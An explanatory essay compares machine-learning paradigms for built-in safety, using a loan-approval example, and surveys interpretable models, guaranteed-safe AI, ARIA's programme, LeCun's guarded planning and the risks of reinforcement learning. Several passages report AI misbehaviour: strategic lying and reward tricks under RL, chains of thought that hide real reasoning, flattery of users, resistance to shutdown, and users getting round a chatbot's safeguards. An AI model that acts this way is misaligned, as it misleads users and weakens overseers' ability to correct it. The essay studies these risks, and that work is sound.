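# Comparing machine learning paradigms by their built-in safety strengths and weaknesses

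## Paradigms, systems and four safety traits

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from data, and not only from instructions written by a programmer. Discussions of its safety often cover five paradigms, or broad ways of building AI systems: decision trees, logic programs, Bayesian models, deep reinforcement learning and transformers. People often rank decision trees and logic programs as the safest and large neural networks as the least safe. People who rank them this way assume that the choice of paradigm partly determines how safe the finished system will be. Safety may instead depend on the particular system, in which case a buyer or a regulator learns little from the name of its paradigm.

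The usual example comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a rejected mortgage applicant who sues a bank, alleging that its algorithm discriminates by race. The bank replies that the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

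### One loan decision, four representations

A smaller loan decision, in which a bank considers only an applicant's account balance and credit score, makes it easier to see what these names refer to. The applicant needs a balance of $60,000 and a score of at least 600, the thresholds used in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025).

A *decision tree* stores this policy as a flowchart. The first test is whether the balance is at least $60,000. If it isn't, the path ends in a leaf marked "refuse". If it is, a second test compares the score with 600 and leads to one of two other leaves. The tree consists only of the tests, their order and the labels on the leaves, and each applicant follows exactly one path. A program can learn the tests from past cases. In the standard procedure, which Domingos describes for yes/no features in *A Few Useful Things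 to Know about Machine Learning*, the program picks the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome and splits the cases by it. It repeats this step on each part until all the cases in a part have the same outcome or no feature reduces the uncertainty further.

A *logic program* holds the policy as a rule with a head and a body:

`approve(X) :- balance(X,B), B >= 60000, score(X,S), S >= 600.`

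The head, on the left, holds for an applicant whenever every condition in the body holds. Any path through a decision tree translates into such a rule, and *Explainable Machine Larning for liver transplantation* (2021) treats decision trees as logic programs in this way. A logic program can also contain rules about the world, which the loan tree cannot. Dasgupta adds one that links debt to credit score. John, an applicant refused for a low score, cannot raise his score directly, but the program finds that paying off his debt would raise it to 620, and the bank would then approve the loan. People can write such rules themselves or learn them from data, as Dasgupta did with a German credit data set.

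A *Bayesian network* replaces the rule with probabilities. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) defines it as a graphical model of the probabilistic relationships among variables. For the loan, the variables might be debt, score, balance and default, with an arrow from debt to score and arrows from score and balance to default. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete case. The output is a probability of default, and the bank sets the cut-off. If an applicant has no credit score, the calculation averages over the possible scores.

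The tables can combine prior judgement with data. Suppose the loan officers' experience of one kind of applicant counts as ten past loans with one default, and the bank then records 40 such loans with nine defaults. The formula Heckerman gives for two-outcome cases adds the counts, (1 + 9) / (10 + 40), which raises the estimated default rate from 10% to 20%. *Classification methods applied to credit scoring* (2016) mentions a use of these models in credit analysis, on the annual reports of Czech engineering firms.

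A *neural network* stores numbers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses a form in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a further set of numbers, and replaces every negative result with zero. The output unit approves the loan if its total is zero or more. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units has 337 adjustable numbers, and training shifts them a little at a time to reduce errors on past loans. Usually no single number ends up meaning "a score of at least 600". *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute review of what was then the common view, cites engineers who found that inspecting such weights and connections seldom explains a result.

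All four could give identical answers for every applicant. If balances come in whole dollars and scores in whole points, a network with four hidden units can copy the tree exactly. Two of the units compute relu(balance − 59,999) and relu(balance − 60,000), where relu(x) is x, or zero if x is negative. The first minus the second is 1 for balances of $60,000 or more and 0 for smaller ones. The other two units do the same for the score, and the output unit approves when the two differences add up to 2. Anyone who knows the construction can read that network about as easily as the tree, though ordinary training on loan records would be very unlikely to produce it.

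### Deep reinforcement learning and transformers

Deep reinforcement learning is poorly suited to a single loan decision because it is a way of learning to act over time. An agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the mapping from states to actions, to increase total reward. The method is "deep" when a neural network represents the policy or estimates the value of actions. DQN, which DeepMind trained to play Atari video games, uses a network to estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. Each training step moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A lender could use the same method to adjust credit limits month by month, with interest as reward and defaults as penalty. The agent's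 choices would then affect its own training data, since a customer whose limit stays low never shows how they would have handled a high one. DQN also has no model of its environment. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), point out that it can reach high scores and still be unable to anticipate that an action leads to a dangerous situation, such as the player's death.

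Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's numbers with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights come from comparing a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at the others. A layered network like the one in the loan example then processes each position separately. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its basic training task is to predict the next token across a huge body of text. To decide on loans, a bank could put its lending policy and the application into the prompt and read off the answer. The decision would then depend both on the trained weights, which may number in the hundreds of billions, and on a page of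 instructions that an employee can quickly rewrite.

The list of five therefore mixes types of model with methods of training. Domingos divides any learning method into a representation, an evaluation function that scores candidate models, and an optimisation procedure that searches for a high-scoring one. Decision trees, logic programs, Bayesian networks and neural networks appear in the table's column of representations, and a transformer would belong there too. Reinforcement learning would not, because it specifies what earns a high score and where the data come from but leaves the representation open. The word "Bayesian" also has two uses, since Heckerman recommends Bayesian methods for other types of model as well as for Bayesian networks.

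A language-model agent can fall under two of the five headings. Developers train a transformer to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks. Claims about transformers and claims about reinforcement learning therefore both apply to an agent that reads loan files, queries a credit bureau and writes to customers, and they may support different conclusions about its safety.

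### Techniques and artefacts

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) deals with this kind of confusion by splitting the idea of a paradigm into techniques and artefacts, which together "weakly" define it. Techniques are the methods and algorithms used to develop a system, such as deep learning or evolutionary computing. Artefacts are the kinds of system that result, such as an agent, a personal assistant or a swarm. The researchers drew up 14 categories of technique and 10 of artefact and used them to count publications. Decision trees and rule learning share a technique category, "declarative machine learning". Deep reinforcement learning comes under reinforcement learning, although it uses neural networks, which have their own category. The researchers allowed such overlaps because AI work so often combines techniques. The loan model is an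 "estimator" artefact in all four of its versions.

Their main example is a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into classes. Interpretability is likely to be a safety challenge if developers build the classifier with deep neural networks, and less so if they use simple decision trees with conditions on the original attributes. Whether a decision tree has this advantage depends on the particular tree. It must be simple, and its tests must refer to original attributes, such as a balance in dollars, rather than quantities constructed in an earlier processing step.

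Safety problems also change when the artefact changes. Work on automated vehicles in the 1980s and 1990s, such as the Eureka Prometheus Project, focused on driver assistance and communication between vehicles. Later projects aimed to build self-driving cars, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note raise much broader concerns.

Below the paradigm there are two more levels to keep apart. A trained model is one particular tree, program or network. A deployed system is that model together with its tools, instructions, permissions, monitors and users. Many of the characteristics in the 2019 survey vary at these lower levels. There Hernández-Orallo and colleagues begin with characteristics already known to matter for safety, in three groups:

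- characteristics internal to the system, such as interpretability, long operation without a reset, a model of itself, and a disposition to modify itself;
- effects of the environment on the system, such as feedback that changes its behaviour, access to its own reward mechanism, and an operator's ability to intervene;
- effects of the system on the environment, such as physical actuators, or a role in which other people rely on it to prevent harm.

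They then list eight wider types of characteristic: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Some of these are closely tied to technique. For example, a system without a model of the world cannot plan with one. Others depend on who deploys the system and where, such as whether it runs for months without a reset or whether a power grid relies on it to prevent a blackout. Both decision trees and transformers can be deployed in these ways.

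### The four traits

*Transparency* is how well people can find out what a model computes and why it gave an output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things a person might understand: the whole model, well enough to work through a prediction by hand in reasonable time; each part taken separately; and the training algorithm, for instance whether it always converges to a unique solution. The three-leaf loan tree is transparent as a whole and in its parts. A tree with 5,000 leaves is too big to hold in mind, though each test in it may still make sense. If a tree's inputs have anonymous labels, the individual tests don't make sense either.

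*Verifiability* is how feasible it is to prove that a model meets an exactly stated requirement, called a specification, on all inputs in a stated set. A bank might want proof that a higher balance, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. It would also have to state which balances and scores the proof must cover. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) compare a model with a trusted reference in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and they want the set to include every conceivable input, however improbable, such as a human body temperature of 27°C. Writing the specification is often harder than proving that the model meets it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a formal design specification as generally infeasible for models that learn patterns from large training sets. Nobody can state in advance exactly which applicants will repay,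 so a proof about balances doesn't show whether the bank lends to the right people.

*Corrigibility* means that a system accepts interruption, change or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an operator's ability to modify the system or update its goals, and call the ability to halt it interruptibility. They also ask whether the system cooperates when the intervention conflicts with its goals. This question hardly arises for the loan tree, which has no goals and no way to resist when the bank replaces its file. It does arise for an agent that plans towards a goal, because a shutdown affects whether the agent reaches it. The organisation around the system also matters, since an official who will be blamed if an override goes wrong may prefer to leave the algorithm's decision alone, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe.

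*Robustness to distribution shift* is how well a model's performance holds up when it is used on data that differ from its training data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes two ways this can fail. The training cases may come from a different distribution, as when a bank trains a model on data from boom years and uses it to lend in a recession. Or they may come from the right distribution but leave some regions empty, such as applicants with large balances and no credit history. In those regions the output depends entirely on the assumptions built into the type of model. Using the model can also cause a shift. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay.

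The traits can come apart. A loan tree from boom years is just as readable in a recession, when its predictions fail.

### Four readings of "built-in"

Engineers have an older notion of built-in safety, called inherently safe design. As Varshney and Alemzadeh explain it, the designer removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen is safer by design than one with equipment to stop the hydrogen igniting. They count interpretable models as a machine-learning counterpart. But no helium-filled airship contains hydrogen, whereas "decision trees are transparent" can mean several things weaker than that every decision tree is transparent.

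Saying that a paradigm has a trait can mean that every member has it. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and only an argument that covers the whole class can establish it. Barceló and colleagues give such an argument for decision trees. They prove that, for every tree, the time a computer needs to find the smallest input change that reverses a decision grows only polynomially with the tree's size. For multilayer networks the same problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method works for all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem can still be easy for particular networks, such as the four-unit copy of the loan tree. If the trait is being understandable to people, the claim is false even for trees. Lipton argues that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks.

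A weaker claim is that a typical member has the trait. This claim is statistical, so it has to be about a specific population, such as the trees in textbooks or the trees that banks run. It can be tested by measuring the trait across many models and comparing the variation within each paradigm with the variation between paradigms. Total variance is the variance of the paradigm averages plus the average variance inside the paradigms. Suppose auditors rate equal numbers of trees and networks for legibility from 0 to 100, and the averages are 70 and 30. The variance between paradigms is then 400. If ratings inside each paradigm have a standard deviation of 10, the paradigm accounts for 80% of the total variance, and knowing a model's paradigm is very useful. If the standard deviation is 30, the paradigm accounts for about 31%, and an auditor would do better to examine the model itself.

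Such a study would have to control for the task, since people tend to use trees for tables of data and large networks for images and text. It would also have to train each type of model more than once because, as Domingos warns, trees learned from different samples of the same phenomenon are often very different. MIRI left open whether the label "logic-based" or "Bayesian network" reliably predicts transparency, since either can express a probabilistic model of the world.

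"Built-in" can also mean that a paradigm's models with the trait are easy to find. A bank that wants a small tree only has to limit the depth, but a bank that trains networks in the ordinary way will not come across the four-unit network. To test for a built-in trait in this sense, researchers would run each paradigm's usual training method many times with the same resources, and record how often the result has the trait and how much extra data, computation or skilled labour is needed to produce it. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the standard objective, low average error, captures neither interpretability nor causality, so developers have to add constraints to obtain them. Those constraints may be much harder to meet in some paradigms than in others.

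The remaining reading is that some members of the paradigm still have the trait at the capability needed. The evidence for it is a capability-matched comparison, which fixes the task and the level of performance, discards every model that falls short, and checks how much of the trait the rest have. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that insisting on interpretable models may lower measured accuracy. Scale matters too. MIRI asked whether a logic-based system with 200 rules that is clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes would still be clearer if each had 100,000. In credit scoring, simple models evidently perform well enough to use. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, and Lipton reports that it gives interpretability as a reason. But nobody has built a decision tree that converses like a large language model,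 so comparing a readable decision tree for loans with an opaque chatbot compares two tasks as much as two paradigms.

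## The case for safety built into the type of model

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described what he called one common view of transparency and reliability. Testing a system from outside, by trying inputs and looking at outputs, gives some confidence that it will work as intended. If people can also read how the system works, they can check it in other ways, including mathematical proof. Logic-based systems are usually easier to read than statistical ones. On this view, when a wrong decision can kill someone or cannot be reversed, developers should put reliability ahead of capability and prefer the readable methods, even though these often predict less well.

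On this view, neural networks are among the least transparent models. So are evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by repeated random variation and selection and often leave the useful code mixed in with irrelevant code. Muehlhauser judged decision trees and Bayesian networks more transparent, relying on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example. He added in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concept isn't necessarily clearer than a large neural network. He still thought the ranking gave researchers a reason to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making the others more transparent.

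This argument assumes that transparency is a property of the model. Muehlhauser himself wondered how much of it comes from the interface people use to inspect the model, and a critic could challenge the argument on that point.

### Why the type of model might matter

The ranking could be right for three reasons. The most familiar is that the parts of some models have stated meanings. In the loan program, `S >= 600` means the same thing wherever it appears, and people fixed that meaning before the program ran. MIRI quotes Galliers, who argued in 1988 that when designers write an agent's properties as logical axioms, others can check whether the axioms contradict each other or have unintended consequences. In ordinary computer code, she thought, such properties are often implicit in the whole system, so nobody can study one alone. Similarly, each row of a Bayesian network's tables is a claim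 that a loan officer can dispute, such as a 30% default rate for applicants with low balances and scores under 600. By contrast, nobody assigns a meaning to a neural network's weights before training. An opponent would deny that a label settles what a part means. A variable called "creditworthy" stands for whatever the bank measured, and an axiom can be precise but false.

People can also check the behaviour of some models part by part. The loan tree's three leaves divide all possible applicants into three groups. The bank requires that a higher balance never turn an approval into a refusal. Only one leaf leads to approval, and it requires a minimum balance and a minimum score, so an applicant who reaches it stays there when the balance rises. This proves that the tree meets the requirement for every applicant, including those no tester would have thought of. Such proofs are called formal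 verification, and engineers have applied them to flight controls, railway controls, pacemakers and compilers. Formal verification is best known in chip design, especially since a faulty division circuit cost Intel $500 million.

For larger systems, this reasoning requires that the parts interact only in ways the checker has listed. Fox, another engineer MIRI quotes, warned in 1993 that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use. Even in CICS, an IBM transaction system often cited as a major application of formal methods, engineers used them on only about a tenth of the system.

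The remaining reason is that a restricted language rules out some behaviours altogether. The loan tree cannot send an email, edit its own file or carry a plan over from one applicant to the next, because its notation cannot express these actions. Designers can also choose narrower restrictions. Suppose the bank scores applicants by w₁ × balance + w₂ × credit score and forbids negative weights. Raising the balance by d changes the score by w₁d, which is never below zero, so no training data can produce a model that lowers an applicant's score for having more money. This argument relies on the disputed assumption that the restriction excludes the harm and leaves the task possible. A tree that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate through addresses, and a language that cannot express a plan is of little use for driving a car.

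### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Many developers train a black box and then fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing that the explanation is wrong in their case.

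A model fitted to explain a black box may match its outputs but compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race may have improved the linear model's fit only by standing in for nonlinear effects of age and criminal history.

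Rudin's alternative is a model "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people already know about the domain. The constraint might be a small number of terms, effects that simply add up, or an output that only rises as a given input rises. Because useful constraints differ between domains, Rudin offers no single definition of interpretability and no list of safe paradigms. Even decision trees aren't automatically interpretable, since Rudin notes that trees grown one split at a time may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

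CORELS, an algorithm from her group, avoids this by searching for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found a provably optimal list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin points out that so many items also leave room for typing mistakes. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being entered incorrectly, about 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

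Rudin argues that a model can be readable without losing accuracy, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, and calls the common belief in a trade-off a myth. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved performance by much more. In a 2018 FICO competition, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. It performed as well as the black boxes and won the competition's Recognition Prize.

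Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, meaning all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Limited data often cannot distinguish between many of these models. She argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though she accepts that this model may be hard to find.

Rudin's group has since worked on finding it. In 2022 it released TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every small decision tree whose score falls within a chosen margin of the best tree's, so that experts can choose among them. The group has also applied the idea to neural networks. One of its image classifiers compares parts of a bird photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to decide the species. These comparisons are the calculation itself, and the network is about as accurate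 as the ordinary one it was adapted from. Her claim is therefore about constrained models, including some deep networks.

An opponent would deny the premise that the Rashomon set for the task contains a model people can understand. Rudin accepts that the premise may be false for some tasks, but she had not encountered one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she wrote with David Carlson, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so their black boxes are poor evidence that none exists. Rudin would like regulators to consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The ban would not affect tasks for which nobody can find such a model.

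### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek proof of safety without requiring that anyone can understand the AI's inner workings. They start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

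Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They grade each component on a scale. The table shows a weak and a strong form from each scale, with an invented example of an agent that adjusts credit limits.

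| Component | For the credit-limit agent | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How limits, spending and income affect repayments | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | No customer's repayments exceed a third of income within a year | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Comprehensive hand-written rules in a formal language |
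| Verifier | Evidence that the agent's decisions obey this rule | Ad hoc tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The world model can describe a set of possible customer behaviours rather than predict what each customer will buy. The verifier then has to show that the rule holds for all of them. For example, the agent might pass only if repayments stay affordable for a customer who spends up to the limit every month and takes the largest pay cut the model allows.

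A proof of this sort is only as reliable as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the effect of model errors. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy with a proof covering n steps will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 365 daily decisions and an ε of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 96%.

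The approach is "agnostic" about how developers produced the AI itself, which may remain a black box, but the world model should ideally be readable. The safety trait therefore belongs to the way a system is assembled, and a transformer could be one of the parts. Engineers can also break the requirement on the whole system into requirements on its components and prove those separately. Some components, such as a self-driving car's object detector, have no exact requirement of their own, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stating the safety requirement for the whole car instead.

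One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Proponents reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, which are usually unstated.

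Opponents would dispute the definition's condition that the world model covers every future effect relevant to the specification. They may grant that a good enough model could exist but doubt that people can build one, or can define "harm" precisely enough to prove its absence. Dalrymple and colleagues think both are easier for narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

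### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Leading AI companies have published little research of this kind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only two were about "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs of how a system will behave. Delaney, Guest and Williams did not expect the companies' incentives for such work to improve much.

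The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, took up the idea with a programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme began in mid-2024, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists its budget as £59m. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It intended success to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

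Progress at the AI companies led ARIA to change the plan. Dalrymple had intended to fund a team to develop the machine-learning abilities that the programme needed, but in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) he explained that he now expected many of them to arrive soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the £18m competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-round projects continue. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as technical adviser, wrote in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely.

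ARIA has since put £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann cites a precedent from the American defence research agency DARPA, whose testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter, and found that formally verified components withstood the attacks. One was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Writing proofs has always scaled poorly with system size, and ARIA hopes that large numbers of AI agents can now do most of it. Dalrymple also sees a use for proofs in training, because a small, trusted proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of test cases, since a proof has to cover every case.

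Most of these guarantees would apply to things that AI produces, such as code and control systems, so an opaque and unreliable model could still do useful work if a proof checker verified its output. Ammann says that people would then mainly be trusting the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which they still have to audit. The approach assumes that a small human team can do this well enough while agents produce the proofs, an assumption open to challenge. Ammann leaves open how far the approach depends on the agents being reliable and aligned. The programme ends in late 2027.

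### Planning against explicit objectives

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reports that he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. His argument is about how a system chooses its actions. In slides from March 2024, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples or feedback. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that large language models depend on it for their safety.

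LeCun calls his alternative "objective-driven AI". In a simple version, the system has a learned world model f, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). People supply a task cost C, which is low when the job is done, and a guardrail g, which is positive when a state is unacceptable. Before acting, the system searches for the sequence of actions that

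minimises C(final state), subject to g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step.

A delivery robot would simulate several routes, discard those that bring it within a metre of a pedestrian, and choose the one that best meets its objective from the rest. If its owner widens the margin to two metres, the robot applies the new margin to its next plan without retraining. Fine-tuning offers no comparable setting. It makes unwanted outputs less likely, but an unusual prompt can still produce one.

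LeCun bases his claim of control on the fact that the search must satisfy the guardrail whatever the system has learned. When Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. Crest Africa quotes him as wanting to "hardwire the architecture" so that a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails. One of his examples is "don't run people over". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he has also compared the remaining risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

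He has also applied the argument to current language-model agents. He said at Brown University in April that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). He said in Seoul in October that recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed defects in existing protections, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

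Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on a world model, but they ask for a verifier and would like human experts to audit the model. LeCun's model would learn from video and other sensory data, which probably puts it near the bottom of their scale, with the trained black-box simulators. His guardrail tests predicted states, so an opponent would argue that the predictions are not accurate enough for the plans the search picks. The search favours whichever plan the model predicts will score best. If the robot's model has never learned that children run out from between parked cars, a fast route along a row of parked cars will score well and look safe.

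## The case that training objectives matter more than model type

People who think training objectives matter most distinguish between fitting a model to data it cannot change and rewarding it for what happens after it acts. Whether the model is a tree or a transformer matters less to them. For example, a bank could fit a three-leaf decision tree for loans to past records so that the leaves predict who repays, or it could try thousands of such trees on live customers and keep whichever earns the most in a year. The live trial might pick a tree that favours people who pay late and owe penalty fees, and that tree would be just as easy to read as the one fitted to past records.

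### Language models before and after open-ended RL

In December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were new, Nadav Brandes applied this distinction to language models in a forum post, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. Brandes argued that a model trained only to predict human text is under little pressure to exceed human ability. Nothing in its training teaches it to plan, so it also has no reason to lie strategically. Developers can make such a model more capable by chaining its predictions together, and people can read the intermediate text. Brandes worried about open-ended RL, which rewards a model for solving problems regardless of how it solves them.

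Prediction training and RL give credit differently. In prediction, the penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Preparing for later tokens can help the model, but it cannot change what those tokens are. In RL, the model writes the whole sequence itself, and a reward at the end makes every token that led to it more likely, including early tokens that set up a later success or a trick that earns the reward. Brandes added that people could no longer trust the chain of thought to show the model's real reasoning.

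Brandes made an exception for RL from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, because it adds little capability. A commenter asked why the worry about strategic lying didn't apply there too. Brandes replied that planning helps a model more with solving hard problems than with writing a pleasing passage. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, is more critical of the method in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). He points out that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than true text, and he attributes chatbots' flattery to this.

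Another reply was that companies were using RL to train models to answer questions correctly, which is much safer than training them to get things done in the world. Brandes agreed that this was safer but expected real-world training to become common, and it has. Bengio now lists "agentic training", in which models learn to use software and deal with people, among the three standard uses of RL.

A machine-learning researcher in the same thread argued that RL could even make models easier to oversee. Suppose a developer trains a large and a small language model to answer sums such as 6 + 2 (mod 5) directly, and only the large one succeeds. The developer then uses RL to train the small model to write out its steps, rewarding the whole chain whenever the answer is right, until it does as well as the large one. Since the small model couldn't do the sums without the steps, its answers probably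 depend on them. The developer can check this by altering a step and seeing whether the answers get worse. The large model does its calculation inside a single pass through the network, where nobody can read it. On this argument, a developer who avoids RL needs a more capable base model to reach the same performance, and more of the reasoning is then hidden.

Brandes rejected the comparison at equal capability and considered it an advantage that systems without RL are weaker. The example is also only a thought experiment, and it depends on the developer keeping the model small. Developers have since applied RL to very large models, so those models now combine hidden reasoning with rewards for results.

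A more basic problem with drawing the line at RL is that prediction can be rewritten as RL. If each action is a guess at the next word and the reward is minus the prediction error, RL trains a predictor. Conversely, a developer can train an agent by RL, record what it does and train a second model to predict the recordings. The second model never receives a reward, but it will copy any cheating in the recordings.

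In practice, training objectives differ in how much of a system's behavior they leave open. A simulated robot that learns to walk by copying recordings of people will walk roughly as people do. If the only reward is for distance covered, it might hop, roll or exploit an error in the simulated physics. But rare, distant rewards are hard to learn from, since random attempts almost never earn them. Developers therefore start from a model that has already learned a lot, or add rewards for intermediate steps, and both methods narrow the range of likely results.

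### A theorem about "strategic" misalignment

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) formalized the distinction as a theorem. They call misalignment strategic when a learner changes the world during training to raise its reward. They call harm agnostic when it appears only later, as when driverless cars put drivers out of work and cause unrest, and they don't count it as an AI problem because any technology can cause it.

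Their formal version has three parts:

- An alignment verifier is a function that looks at a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to people and 0 if it isn't.
- A distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if the verifier accepts a random sequence with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A learner is δ-non-strategic if it trains in a "buffered" environment, such as a simulator, and the policy it produces gives a δ-aligned distribution there.

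The loan records can illustrate the proof of the theorem that learning from data is non-strategic. Each state is a past customer's details x and the outcome y, repaid or defaulted. The model receives x, and its action is a prediction h(x). Training draws records at random, and the choice of h doesn't affect which records are drawn. The verifier receives the states but not the actions, so its verdict is the same whatever the model predicts. If the original records are acceptable, every possible model passes.

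"Every possible model" includes one that refuses all black applicants. Under the theorem, this isn't strategic misalignment, because the refusals leave the old records unchanged. The proof here depends on leaving actions out of the verifier's view, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say loses no generality. If the state also recorded the bank's decision, different models would produce different states, the verifier could accept some and reject others, and the proof would fail.

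The proof also requires the data to be independent of the model. A bank that retrains its model every month on the customers it approved violates this condition, because the model shapes its own training data, as the credit-limit agent did. So does a video service that retrains on viewing habits its recommendations helped form. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat Netflix binge-watching as agnostic because the habit emerged after training, but that argument is harder to defend when the model is continually retrained.

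The theorem shows that a learner fitted to fixed records cannot gain during training by changing the world. This holds for trees and transformers alike, which supports the view that the objective matters more than the type of model. But the theorem does not cover how the model behaves once someone uses it, so the result is narrower than the paper's description of such learning as "safe".

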